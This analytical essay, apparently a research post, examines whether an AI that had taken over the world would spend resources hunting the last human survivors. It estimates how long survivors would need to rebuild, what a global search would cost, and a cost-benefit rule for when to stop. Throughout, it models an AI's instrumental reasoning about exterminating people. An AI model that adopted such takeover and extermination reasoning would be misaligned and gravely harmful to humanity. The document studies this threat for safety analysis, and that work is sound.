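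Survivors could begin with simpler chips. The first commercial microprocessor, which Intel sold in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's calculations. Nvidia's H100, which many companies used to train AI in the mid-2020s, has 80 billion. A society with a few good laboratories might make something like the 1971 chip, which would be very useful for controlling machinery, but it would still be about fifty years of worldwide industrial effort away from making an H100.

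### How long recovery might take

Researchers who study recovery from collapse mostly ask about industry in general. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on catastrophes that fall short of extinction, notes that "recovery" has no standard definition and proposes that a civilization has recovered when it regains technology that could cause its own collapse. People had nuclear weapons long before they had capable AI, so a society could meet that definition and still pose no danger to a victorious AI for many decades.

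Rodriguez's draft attempts the most detailed numerical estimate. She considers a world in which people have gone back to hunting and gathering, and expects farming to return within years if the climate allows it, because it arose separately in several parts of the world soon after the last glacial period ended.

Industry is harder to judge because it has arisen only once. It may take very unusual luck, but trade already connected much of the world by the 18th century, so British methods spread before anyone else could invent them independently. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song dynasty China came close to an industrial revolution, while others think Britain had a combination of coal, high wages and scientific culture that those societies lacked. Nobody can tell from a single case how long industry would usually take to arise. Rodriguez estimated an average of 10,000 years from farming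 to industry, or 90,000 if Britain's success was a lucky accident.

Rodriguez then estimated how much faster recovery would be for people living among the remains of an industrial society, giving each factor a multiplier. The combined effect of leftover materials and depleted resources might change the speed by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5. Knowledge from books might speed recovery up 1.1 to 2 times, faster population growth 1.1 to 3 times, and surviving institutions and values 5 to 10 times. She also allowed for a slight slowdown if people turned against technology. Multiplied together, these factors make recovery 3 to 90 times as fast. Her best-case estimate is therefore 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic estimate is 1,000 to 33,000 years.

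Her assumptions justify wider ranges than these. She divides the average of 10,000 years by 3 and by 90, but she also thinks the wait could by chance be anything from 500 to 30,000 years. Including that uncertainty widens the range to between about 6 and 11,000 years. The result also depends heavily on institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. Without that factor, the best-case range becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

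Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong. She published it more than two years after she stopped working on it, and by then she thought it somewhat more likely that survivors would never regain advanced technology, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for millennia. In her interview with Wiblin and Harris, after writing the draft, she had guessed that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at the longest. One commenter on the draft thought even estimates like that were far too gloomy and expected most collapsed societies to be well into 20th-century technology within ten years. But the commenter seems to have been thinking of a collapse with billions of survivors, and the groups considered here are much smaller.

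Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse*, estimates recovery time from how long each stage of development took in the past. The move from hunting and gathering to established farming took about 2,000 years in the Near East. Going from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society typically took about 2,500 years, according to a study of 23 historical regions. Reaching the level of today's richest countries took roughly another 500 years, judging by the falling share of people who work in agriculture. All three stages together would take about 5,000 years in good conditions, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial society is likely, but is quite unsure whether people would get any further.

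By this estimate, the valley with oxen and a library is at the start of the last stage, so it might need 500 years, or fewer if its books are good.

Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse and recovery for the collection *How Worlds Collapse*, is fairly optimistic. In a comment on the script by A Happier World, he said the chapter concludes that a collapse from which people never recover is unlikely but can't be ruled out. *From regions to the world*, a study of global crises since the third century, argues instead that the modern world has become a single connected system, and that people would be unlikely to recover if it collapsed. When Rome fell, other civilizations carried on, but survivors of a global collapse would have no intact civilization to learn from or trade with.

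These estimates are also for survivors who have the planet to themselves. A victorious AI might be using the best mines, rivers and coal deposits, and it would probably have melted down the skyscrapers long before survivors reached them. If the AI is building a lot, the estimates are therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

### Whether knowledge and better algorithms could shorten the path

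The best reason to expect a faster recovery is that survivors would already know what is possible. Dartnell points out that the Romans could make glass, so they could have built a microscope and discovered germs if someone had told them what to try. In 80,000 Hours' compilation *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), he says that a few useful instructions can cut out hundreds of years of trial and error. Many instructions would survive. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, including about 80,000 in countries with very dry regions that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in dry places can last for centuries.

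People have sometimes been able to reproduce a technology from an example of it, but not always. In several periods, people who acquired guns worked out how to make them and soon improved on them. But the Romans built the Pantheon in concrete, and for many centuries people could visit it without being able to make the material. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris about a Cold War missile technology that may be the closest parallel to a lithography machine. Spies stole the blueprints, but their country still couldn't reproduce it, though it presumably had engineers, factories and strong reasons to try. Survivors who found a defunct lithography machine in a ruined chip plant would have none of the suppliers who made its parts, and no blueprints, since companies keep many of the details secret.

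China shows how fast a country can industrialize using existing knowledge in good conditions. According to Jehn, the share of Chinese workers in agriculture fell from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, a change that took the first industrial countries centuries. But China could buy machines from countries that already made them, send students abroad and sell goods to rich customers, while survivors would have only the books. And around 2020, China still couldn't make the most advanced lithography machines, even with 1.4 billion people. Fifty years therefore looks like an optimistic estimate for rebuilding ordinary industry, and too short for rebuilding the capacity to make the best chips.

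Better algorithms would let survivors skip part of the chain. These are methods of training or running an AI that get the same abilities from less computing. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a machine that thinks as well as a person does not, in principle, need a power station. A survivor might find a method that works on a single server.

The training run that would take one server 24,000 years would take 24 years with algorithms a thousand times as efficient, and the server would probably break down first. With algorithms a million times as efficient, the run would take about nine days. A discovery that large would make the bunker dangerous even without mines or chip plants.

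However, the engineers would have to make the discovery with very few computers. Researchers usually find better methods by testing many ideas, and each test takes computing time. The engineers would also have to succeed before the bunker's chips wear out, because a new algorithm would not help people whose best computer is a copy of the 1971 microprocessor. Most importantly, the victorious AI could use better algorithms too. It has had far more computers to search with and has probably found most of what the engineers could find. A million-fold improvement would make the survivors' AI much more capable than anyone would expect from one server, but it would not narrow the gap if the victorious AI already had the same improvement.

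### How far ahead the AI would be

Suppose the AI's economy, meaning all its factories, power plants and computers, doubles every year. It grows about a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty. In those thirty years, the group with 64 servers has gone down to one, and the children in the valley have grown up and had children of their own. Even the shortest time in Rodriguez's best-case range, 100 years, is more than three times that long.

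Yearly doubling is an assumption, and it could not continue for thirty years on Earth unless the AI also became much more efficient. If the AI started with one data center the size of Colossus 2 and doubled its power use every year, within 28 years it would need more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth provides. It would have to slow down or expand into space. The figure of a billion is therefore better as an illustration of how quickly doubling adds up than as a forecast.

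The survivors would be far behind even if the AI's economy grew much more slowly. If it doubled every year for ten years and then stopped growing, the AI would have the equivalent of a thousand such data centers, while the survivors would have none and would be running out of stored food. If it grew by only 3% a year, about as fast as the human economy has grown in recent decades, it would be 19 times as large after a century and over two million times as large after the 500 years that Jehn's last stage takes.

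If survivors did one day finish a data center and use it to train an AI as good as the best people had ever built, that AI would only match the victorious AI as it was on the day of the takeover, or perhaps somewhat earlier. The victorious AI would have become more capable since then.

The survivors' AI could, however, try to grow. If it also doubled every year, and the victorious AI had stopped at a thousand data centers, it could catch up in ten years starting from one data center, or in about 27 starting from a single server. This is the most plausible way for survivors to produce a real rival, but it requires the victorious AI to have stopped growing, left a great deal of land, metal and energy unused, and failed to notice or act while someone else built hundreds of data centers. An AI that kept expanding would not give a rival this chance, and one that had stopped could prevent it by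 checking every few years whether anyone was building power stations.

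## What it would cost to find and reach the last survivors

A group of survivors that builds power stations would be hard to miss, but an AI that wanted everyone dead would also have to find the family with a vegetable patch, which is much easier to overlook. How hard that would be depends partly on how much the AI owns. People who think a superintelligence could easily find everyone tend to leave this out, as do people who think nobody, however clever, could find every last person on a planet this size. A search that needs ten times as many machines as one AI has might take another AI's factories a day to supply.

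### What RAND found

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organization, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove it. They defined extinction as the death of every human and asked whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

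RAND researchers looked at nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the planet. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, even with every warhead in the world. They could not rule out extinction by pandemic, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), but some communities would cut themselves off and the AI would still have to reach them. Extreme heating was the only case the team thought could leave humans nowhere to live, and so the only one in which the AI wouldn't have to find anyone, although the team was unsure what an AI would contribute.

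Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99% of the people on Earth. More than 800,000 would still be alive, and he thinks a few thousand are enough to revive the species eventually. An AI that had killed 99.99% of people would still have to kill more than 99% of the survivors to reach that minimum.

He lists four things an AI would need to kill everyone. It would need the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, and the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without humans to maintain it, because it would still have to act against the survivors after society collapsed. At that point, according to the report as quoted by The Sociable, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down."

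A victorious AI already has most of what it needs to hunt down the last survivors. It no longer needs to deceive anyone, it controls whatever physical systems still work, and it can operate without human technicians, since otherwise it would not have outlasted civilization. The remaining requirement is the aim of killing everyone. The RAND study assumes that aim, so it helps in judging how hard the follow-up would be, but it can't settle whether an AI would bother.

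Some teams in the 2022 forecasting tournament also thought it would be hard to track down survivors. Hadshar quotes one team that expected finding enough people to be "incredibly resource intensive" and thought an AI would have to be explicitly focused on extinction to do it. The same team doubted that even an AI bent on turning everything into paperclips would search every small island and jungle village for the materials in people's bodies. Another team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, about as hostile a place as they could think of. Some forecasters answered that an AI would have technologies nobody has thought of yet.

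None of these rationales includes a budget, so it is hard to know what "resource intensive" means. Some of the difficulty also came from the question the forecasters had to answer. One team stressed the logistics of killing some eight billion people within the 78 years left until 2100. A victorious AI would start with most of those people already dead and would have no reason to finish by 2100.

### Control first, and no deadline

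The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to draw public attention to such risks, made a similar point about time in its reply to RAND. It thinks the RAND team overlooked that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and a country of nine million surrendered, roughly one death for every 8,000 people who came under German control. An AI could likewise take control first, with few deaths or none, and then, if it wanted to, cause extinction by any means and over any period, since it would have billions of years available.

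This is a fair criticism of a study that looks for ways to kill everyone directly. It also helps explain why a victorious AI might need only a small share of its resources for the job, since it could spread the work over centuries or wait until it had more resources. But it would have to find survivors faster than their numbers grew. If a population of 800,000 grew by 1% a year, there would be 8,000 more people after the first year, and an AI that found fewer than that each year would never finish.

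The reply doesn't explain why the AI would kill the survivors. Having no deadline makes the killing easier to fit in, but it also lets the AI put it off forever.

Rotterdam is also a poor guide to scattered survivors. Dutch commanders could surrender for a whole army, and their soldiers obeyed them. An AI can't give orders to people who have no radio and no ruler, and news of a surrender doesn't always reach everyone or convince those it reaches. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier, took 29 years to accept Japan's surrender in the Second World War.

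### Onoda and the Lykovs

The Japanese army sent Onoda, an intelligence officer, to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944. He had orders not to surrender, and he thought the leaflets announcing the end of the war were a trick. Lubang is only about 25 kilometers long, and the islanders knew that Onoda and his three companions were there because the soldiers raided farms and killed some of the islanders. One companion surrendered in 1950, and the other two died in gunfights, the second in 1972. Search parties repeatedly failed to bring Onoda out. In February 1974 a young Japanese traveler, Norio Suzuki, went looking for him and met him within days. Onoda came out the following month, after his former commander flew in to relieve him of duty.

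The Lykovs were Old Believers, a Russian religious minority with a long history of persecution. Karp Lykov took his wife and two children into the Siberian forest in 1936, and they had two more children there. The family lived about 250 kilometers from the nearest settlement and had almost no contact with anyone until 1978, when a helicopter pilot looking for a place to land some geologists happened to see their garden.

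Onoda's case shows that searchers can know roughly where someone is on a small island and still not catch him for decades. The Lykov family went unnoticed for forty years in a country with an air force and a large secret police, but their case is weaker evidence because hardly anyone was looking for them or had much reason to.

Both cases are weak evidence about what a victorious AI could do. Onoda's searchers were people on foot who eventually had to go home, and many of them wanted him back alive. A tireless searcher that could keep a thousand machines on Lubang for thirty years would presumably have done better, but no one knows by how much. The historical record also includes only the hidden people who eventually turned up, so we can't use it to estimate what share a search would miss.

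The two cases do show how much people give up by hiding. Onoda lived partly on stolen food. The Lykovs' metal pots rusted away, and Akulina, the mother, starved in 1961 after snow in June ruined the crops. People who live like this may stay hidden for a very long time, but they can't run a school, let alone a chip plant. So the survivors who are hardest to find would tend to be among the least dangerous. The engineers in their bunker are an exception until their fuel runs out.

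### Half a sentence in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a searcher with far greater means. In the darker of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills most of humanity within hours in mid-2030. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as preppers in bunkers and sailors on submarines. The scenario covers this search in half a sentence, without giving the number of survivors, how long the drones need or what the operation costs, although it does estimate how many robots the factories make each month.

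The robot figures in AI 2027 suggest why it could cover the hunt for survivors so briefly. By the end of 2028, factories are making a million robots a month in an economy that doubles every year or faster. At that pace, they would make more than 30 million robots by mid-2030. Even if 800,000 people survived, Consensus-1 would have about 40 robots for each of them. Many of the robots would already be nearby, because the AI has spent three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Its goals also come partly from an earlier AI built to eliminate potential threats, so it would have little need to consider whether the survivors were worth the effort.

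Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step on the way to extinction doesn't automatically support the next. *AI 2027* offers no separate argument that drones would hunt down every survivor. That seems plausible for an AI with 40 robots per survivor, but a reader who doubts that the robot economy would grow so fast has no other reason to believe it.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to an earlier part of the story in *My response to AI 2027*. He thinks such a "clean victory" is unlikely because people would have much better defenses by 2030. If AI has cured cancer and aging by then, as in the scenario, it should also be able to give people cleaner air, early warning of new diseases and stronger immune systems. An attack might then partly fail, and Buterin thinks a high chance of that could deter an AI that is already powerful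 and has something to lose.

Buterin's argument is about the attack, not the later search, but a messier attack would leave more people alive, with more equipment, and so make the search harder. The argument is weaker once the AI has won, because his defenses work only if the AI doesn't control all the authorities that run them, can't hack them and can't talk people out of wanting them. After a completed takeover, presumably none of these conditions would hold. Deterrence would also be weaker, because scattered survivors could do little to punish the AI for a hunt that went wrong.

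Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, conceded part of the objection. His gut feeling is that real events would be a lot less clean than the scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save words. He could imagine a messy war instead, but he still thinks the situation would be grim for humanity. Another commenter pointed out that the defensive technology would come from AIs, and that the best ones, all on the same side, could fail to produce it or produce poor versions. Neither discussed the drones, but Kokotajlo's remark about saving words is a good reason not to treat the half sentence about them as an estimate.

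### Why the last survivors cost the most

One of the tournament teams, quoted by Hadshar, expected that after a disaster killed most people in the cities, the isolated groups that remained "would become increasingly difficult to eradicate".

Survivors become harder to find as their numbers fall, partly because there is more land to search for each one. Earth has about 149 million square kilometers of land. That is less than two square kilometers per person if 80 million people survive, but nearly 19,000 if 8,000 do, not much less than the area of Wales. Searching an empty valley takes about as much work as searching an inhabited one, so finding each of the 8,000 takes roughly 10,000 times as much work.

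The total effort of finding survivors grows much more slowly than the effort per person found. If each search of the whole planet finds nine out of ten of the people still alive, then starting from 80 million, the first search finds 72 million people and the eighth finds about seven. Both searches take the same effort, so the effort per person is ten million times greater in the eighth. After that search, the AI can expect less than one person to be left, and its total effort is only eight times that of the first search. The task may therefore look easy when judged by the total effort, even though it looks hopeless when judged by the effort of finding the last person.

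These numbers are too favorable to the AI because they are based on the assumption that everyone is equally easy to find. A search finds the easiest people first, and later searches will probably miss the others for the same reasons the first one did. If a thousand people live in places where each search has only a 1% chance of finding any given person, the AI needs almost 700 searches before it can expect fewer than one of them to be left. If there are places where its searches never find anyone, repeating them won't help, and the AI has to invent a better kind of search.

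The AI also wouldn't know when it had finished. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that one hidden group remains, and it searches again and finds nobody. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such a group, the chance that one remains falls to about 9%. If the search had only a 1% chance of finding it, the chance that one remains falls only to 49.7%. The AI can stop fairly early if it accepts a small chance of having missed someone, but it might never stop if it insists on certainty.

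Finding and reaching each remaining person could continue to take little extra effort if the AI's machines were already nearly everywhere for other reasons, such as mining or generating power, and if they didn't keep missing any group. The mop-up in *AI 2027* more or less assumes both. An AI that had settled in a few industrial regions and left the rest of the planet alone would have to send machines everywhere else just for the search.

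### The same search for a small AI and a large one

Nobody knows what a thorough search would take, so this section uses the example of a million robots working for ten years. An AI that has just won and has 100,000 robots, most of them busy running power plants and factories, couldn't do this because it would need ten times as many robots as it has. In *AI 2027*, factories are making a million robots a month at the end of 2028. If production doubled every year after that, five years later they would be making about a million a day.

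The AI with 100,000 robots could also wait. If it doubled its robots every year, it would have about 100 million after ten years, and the search would need only 1% of them. The forecasters who thought hunting people down would take too much effort may have been picturing an AI near the start of this growth, while people who think it would be trivial usually picture one near the end or well past it.

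The search would use a tiny share of the AI's long-run energy resources. A million robots that each draw one kilowatt for ten years would use about one part in 200 trillion trillion of the energy the sun will give off over the next five billion years. An AI that expects to collect most of that energy could repeat the search thousands of times and still use a negligible share of it.

The AI would lose much more from delay than from the energy used. If its economy doubles every year and the search takes 1% of its robots away from building more robots, the whole economy falls about five days behind. Five days out of five billion years is about three trillionths, which is still tiny but hundreds of trillions of times larger than the share of energy.

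An AI in a growing economy can reduce the delay by starting the search later. If it waited another ten years, the same million robots would be about 0.001% of what it had, and the search would set it back by only about seven minutes. But it would have to accept whatever risk the survivors posed in the meantime.

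## Weighing the risk from survivors against the cost of pursuit

A search that sets the AI's economy back five days is only a small setback, but it would still be a waste if the survivors were never going to harm the AI. To decide whether to search, the AI has to compare the setback with the risk that the search would remove.

Let p be the chance that survivors eventually do the AI serious harm if it doesn't pursue them, and p′ the chance that they do so if it does. Let L be the share of its long-run resources that the AI would lose if the harm happened, and C the cost of pursuit as a share of the same total. If the AI cares only about how much it can expect to end up with, it should pursue survivors when

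(p − p′) × L > C

In the earlier example, a group has a one-in-a-million chance of depriving the AI of a tenth of its resources. If a search has a 90% chance of finding the group, it would cut the risk to one in ten million. That reduction is worth 90 billionths of the AI's long-run resources, so the AI should search if searching uses less than that.

The risk p must be the risk that remains after the AI has taken easier precautions, such as guarding its most important sites or watching the survivors. If those precautions remove nine tenths of the danger, pursuit can remove at most the remaining tenth. p′ is more than zero, since a search can miss people. It could be higher than p, because farmers who would have kept away from the AI for centuries have a reason to fight it once it starts killing their neighbors.

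### Trying the rule on Christiano's figures

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that security against humanity, by killing or any other means, would take much less than a trillionth of resources and leave much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. For scale, he notes that a trillionth of all humanity's resources is about $100 a year.

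Take both of his limits as exact values. The AI has spent its trillionth, and the remaining chance of harm is one in a billion. Now suppose that it could halve this risk by spending another trillionth on pursuit. (Christiano doesn't estimate what a second trillionth would buy, so the halving is just an assumption.)

If the harm is total defeat, L is 1. Halving the risk is then worth half a billionth of the AI's resources, or 500 trillionths, and takes only one trillionth, so the AI should clearly do it. But if survivors could take only one part in ten thousand of its resources, halving the risk is worth a twentieth of a trillionth, and the AI would be spending 20 times too much. The AI would break even if survivors could take one part in 500.

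For the same survivors and the same search, whether pursuit is worthwhile depends on how bad Christiano's "serious inconvenience" would be. The phrase could mean anything from losing a power station to losing a war.

His figures also can't settle the matter because both are upper limits. If the remaining risk is one in a trillion, halving it is not worth a trillionth of the AI's resources, even if the AI could lose everything. If halving it takes only a thousandth of a trillionth, it becomes worthwhile. Christiano wanted to show that both numbers are tiny, so he didn't need to know which was smaller.

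A one-in-a-billion estimate may also be too confident. It relies on the AI's whole picture of the survivors being right, and the chance of a mistake somewhere in that picture is probably higher than one in a billion. This raises p, which favors pursuit. But the AI could be just as wrong about what would happen if it started hunting people, so the uncertainty doesn't only favor pursuit.

### What a delay costs

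A search would reduce the AI's resources mainly through delay, so the AI needs to estimate how much it would lose by waiting. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and that the AI would probably lose well under a billionth of its long-run resources as a result. A month's delay loses the same amount whether the AI spends it building shelters or searching mountains. If that loss is at most a billionth, an hour's delay loses at most about 1.4 trillionths.

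The actual loss from delay may be much smaller. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord explains that the expansion of space carries galaxies out of reach, so a civilization that sets out later can get to fewer of them. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. At that rate, the loss from a month's delay is about a sixtieth of Greenblatt's limit. The AI would lose a trillionth of its resources by delaying 44 minutes at Greenblatt's limit, or 44 hours at Ord's rate.

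The five-day setback therefore means a loss of 2.7 trillionths at Ord's rate, and at most 164 trillionths at Greenblatt's limit. Both figures assume that losing five days of growth on Earth makes the AI five days late everywhere else. If its ships have already left, or if it has machines that its expansion doesn't need, the search might delay it by much less. Ord's rate also depends on the standard view that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, which he says is well supported but not settled.

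The same exchange rates help estimate L. At Ord's rate, losing one ten-thousandth of its resources would be as bad for the AI as a delay of 500,000 years, and sabotage would rarely do that much damage. If survivors wrecked an important plant and set the AI back ten years, it would lose about two billionths of its resources. Five days is 1/730 of ten years, so a five-day search would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of such sabotage by more than 1 in 730. Survivors could probably make the AI lose everything only by producing a rival AI that won.

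Ord was writing about human civilization, but his comparison fits the rule with L set to 1. He says a year's delay is worth it if going more slowly improves the chance of reaching the launch date by just one part in five billion. The reachable volume would take about 50 million years to shrink by 1%, so a patient AI should be willing to wait that long to remove a 1% chance of losing everything. For an AI like this, a five-day search is a very small delay to accept for security, provided that the survivors really could take everything.

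### Why astronomical stakes do not settle it

One argument for pursuit is that an AI with billions of galaxies to lose could not tolerate any risk. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Halving a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all would save ten galaxies on average, which seems like an overwhelming reason to hunt down a few thousand people.

But the trillionth that the AI spends on the hunt is also astronomical, since a trillionth of 20 billion galaxies is a fiftieth of a galaxy, or at least a billion stars by Ord's figures. The hunt saves ten galaxies on average, which is 500 times as much, the same ratio as before. If the reachable universe were a thousand times larger, the hunt would save 10,000 galaxies and use 20, and the ratio would still be 500. If survivors could take only one part in ten thousand of the reachable universe, the hunt would save a thousandth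 of a galaxy on average, less than the fiftieth it would use. Ord likewise says that for most purposes the relative loss matters, even though the absolute loss from delay is thousands of stars every second.

A million search robots use the same amount of electricity however many galaxies there are, so the larger the stakes, the less that electricity matters by comparison. This changes little, because the electricity already mattered far less than the delay, and the loss from delay grows with the stakes.

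Some of the losses survivors could cause don't grow either. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page of their book's online supplement, that Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. The sun is one of at least a billion trillion stars within reach. Once the AI has spread to other stars, pursuing survivors who could only take back the Earth would not be worth a seven-minute delay, even if they were certain to succeed. Large stakes favor pursuit only if survivors could make something that would follow the AI into space.

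### AIs that value resources differently

The rule treats every trillionth of the AI's resources as equally valuable, now or later. That is a reasonable starting point for an AI that can always use more and doesn't mind waiting, but not every AI would be like that.

An AI with a limited goal may still have reason to pursue survivors after achieving it. Like Bostrom's agent that never stops checking its 32 paperclips, it could always use more resources to make sure. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a superintelligence that wants only to paint a particular car red, and then builds defenses so that nobody ever paints it blue. Such an AI gives up almost nothing it cares about by using a trillionth, or even a tenth, of its resources on pursuit. In the rule, C is close to zero, so any reduction in risk is worth having.

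The car example works only if survivors could someday reach the car and the AI wants it to stay red forever. An AI that wanted it red only until Friday would have no reason to pursue survivors after that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect real AIs to have many goals, and think that one goal without a limit is enough to make an AI want all the resources it can get. If they are right, the AI would have other uses for the resources it spent on pursuit, and the original rule is a better guide than the car example.

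Impatience has the opposite effect. Suppose the AI produces a steady amount every year and values things 5% less for each year it has to wait. Everything more than 200 years away is then worth about 0.004% of the total, while a five-day delay would lose it 0.07%. It would refuse the delay even if the survivors were certain to ruin it in two centuries.

A threat due next year would still matter to this AI, but a five-day search would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of ruin by more than about 0.07%, compared with 2.7 in a trillion for the patient AI. The impatient AI might therefore ignore a bunker that the patient AI would search at once. Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI gains less from distant rewards and is more inclined to accept a deal from humans.

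The AI could also be extremely averse to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs this way, so that a misaligned AI would rather take a small, reliable wage than gamble on a takeover. In the paper's main example, an AI with w dollars has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w), where utility measures how good the outcome is by the AI's own standards. Utility rises steeply over the first few hundred dollars and then barely rises, so this AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the whole universe.

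If such an AI somehow won, it would be willing to spend half of everything it owned to halve a one-in-a-billion chance of survivors taking everything from it, and it would hardly notice the loss. But it would not spend much to stop survivors who could take only part of what it owned, even a large part, because an AI that loses 99% of a planet still has far more than a few hundred dollars.

Even then, the AI might have better ways to protect itself than pursuing survivors. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that such AIs care almost as much about limiting the losses from a catastrophe as about preventing it. With the utility function above, a hidden reserve worth $1,000 would preserve over 99.99% of the AI's utility if it lost everything else, and hiding that much is presumably easier than searching a planet for survivors.

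It is also unclear how often the winning AI would be like this. Such an AI would attempt a takeover only if it thought success was more likely than getting paid for cooperating, and training might fail to produce this caution. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether models trained to be cautious about small gambles are also cautious about enormous ones. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, the caution carries over substantially but imperfectly.

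The paper also describes how a risk-averse AI that valued only human welfare might drive humanity extinct to guard against a tiny chance of an even worse fate. Such an AI would have a reason to kill survivors even if they posed no threat to it.

### When to stop searching

The AI can apply the rule again before each new search, so it doesn't have to commit to hunting everyone or no one. It should stop when the next search would take more resources than the reduction in risk justifies.

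In the earlier example, there are 80 million survivors, and each search finds nine out of ten of the people still alive. Suppose the survivors together start with a one-in-a-million chance of defeating the AI completely, and each search causes a five-day delay. For simplicity, assume everyone is equally dangerous, so the risk falls in proportion to the population.

At Ord's rate, each search loses the AI 2.7 trillionths. The first removes 900,000 trillionths of risk, so it is well worth doing. The sixth removes nine trillionths and is still worth doing. The seventh would remove only 0.9 trillionths, so the AI stops after six searches, with 80 people still alive. It may well know that they exist, but it leaves them alone because it would expect to lose more by searching again than by letting them live.

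The number left depends heavily on the price of delay and on what survivors could take:

| If survivors succeed, the AI loses | People left when a delay costs Ord's rate | People left when a delay costs Greenblatt's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80 | 8,000 |
| One part in ten thousand | 800,000 | 80 million |

In the last case the AI never starts, because even the first search costs more than it is worth.

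Survivors would not all be equally dangerous, and the hardest to find tend to be the least dangerous, so the AI would usually stop sooner than in this example. It could also save effort by pursuing particular groups instead of sweeping the whole planet. Suppose that removing any one group causes an hour's delay. If the engineers in the bunker have a one-in-a-billion chance of defeating the AI, pursuing them would be worthwhile at both Ord's rate and Greenblatt's limit. Pursuing a valley of farmers with a one-in-a-trillion chance would be worthwhile only at Ord's rate, and pursuing the foragers, with a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, would be worthwhile at neither. These odds are invented, but they show that the AI could have good reason to kill one group and leave another alone.

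The AI could also resume the pursuit after stopping. A small group of survivors can grow, and the AI can apply the rule again in a later century, when it may have more machines and a different estimate of the danger.

The analysis so far assumes that the AI knows how many people remain, but it usually wouldn't. Conservation managers face the same problem when removing an invasive species, because an empty survey can mean that the species is gone or that the searchers missed it. Stopping too early lets the species spread again, while stopping too late wastes money on needless searches. The review *Invasive species eradication* notes that many programs rely on rules of thumb, such as declaring success after two years without seeing an animal pest. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, instead calculated how many empty surveys a manager should carry out to minimize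 the total expected cost.

*Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant* quantifies this trade-off at two Japanese sites. It assumes that stopping while ants remained would cost the same as 60 months of monitoring at one site and 88 at the other. The cheapest policy was to stop at 95% confidence that the ants were gone, which left a 5% chance of failure. Continuing to 99% confidence would have cost 21% to 24% more.

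The AI could reason in the same way about the hidden group that it thinks has a 50% chance of existing. Suppose that the group, if real, has a one-in-a-billion chance of defeating the AI. If each search costs 2.7 trillionths and has a 90% chance of finding the group, the AI should stop once it thinks the chance that the group is still there is below 0.3%, which takes three empty searches. If each search has only a 1% chance of finding the group, each is worth less, so the AI should give up after about a hundred, when it still thinks there is a 27% chance that people are out there.

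### Cheap to kill and cheap to ignore

An AI can lose a trivial share of its resources whether it kills the survivors or ignores them, but one loss can still be much larger than the other. Suppose the survivors have a one-in-a-billion chance of taking one part in ten thousand of the AI's resources. Ignoring them would lose the AI a tenth of a trillionth of its resources on average, while a five-day search would lose it 2.7 trillionths at Ord's rate, which is 27 times as much. On Christiano's scale, where a trillionth is $100 a year for all of humanity, those losses are $10 and $270 a year.

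If the survivors could take everything, the search would still cost $270 a year, but ignoring them would cost $100,000. Both amounts are trivial for a whole civilization, so showing that one is trivial doesn't establish which is larger.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about keeping people alive. They write that you could easily keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't, because you have no reason to. They are arguing against the hope that an AI would spare humanity simply because it could easily do so. Their argument applies equally to killing the last survivors, since an AI that can easily hunt them down also needs a reason to do it.

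A small preference could supply that reason, whether it came from the AI's training or from a deal with someone else who cared about humans. How small depends on how much the survivors could take. If they could take only one part in ten thousand, a search with a 90% chance of success removes $9 worth of risk and costs $270. An AI would hunt them if it would pay $300 a year to have them dead, but not if it had no such wish. If they could take everything, the same search removes $90,000 worth of risk, so even an AI that would pay $300 a year to keep them alive would hunt them. It would spare them only if it valued their survival at nearly $100,000 a year.

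This agrees with Greenblatt's view that an extremely small motive to keep people alive is unlikely to save many of them when killing them helps the AI gain or keep power. Christiano is right that a tiny preference can decide whether the AI spares survivors, but only if it outweighs the difference between what the AI would lose by leaving them alone and what it would lose by hunting them down.

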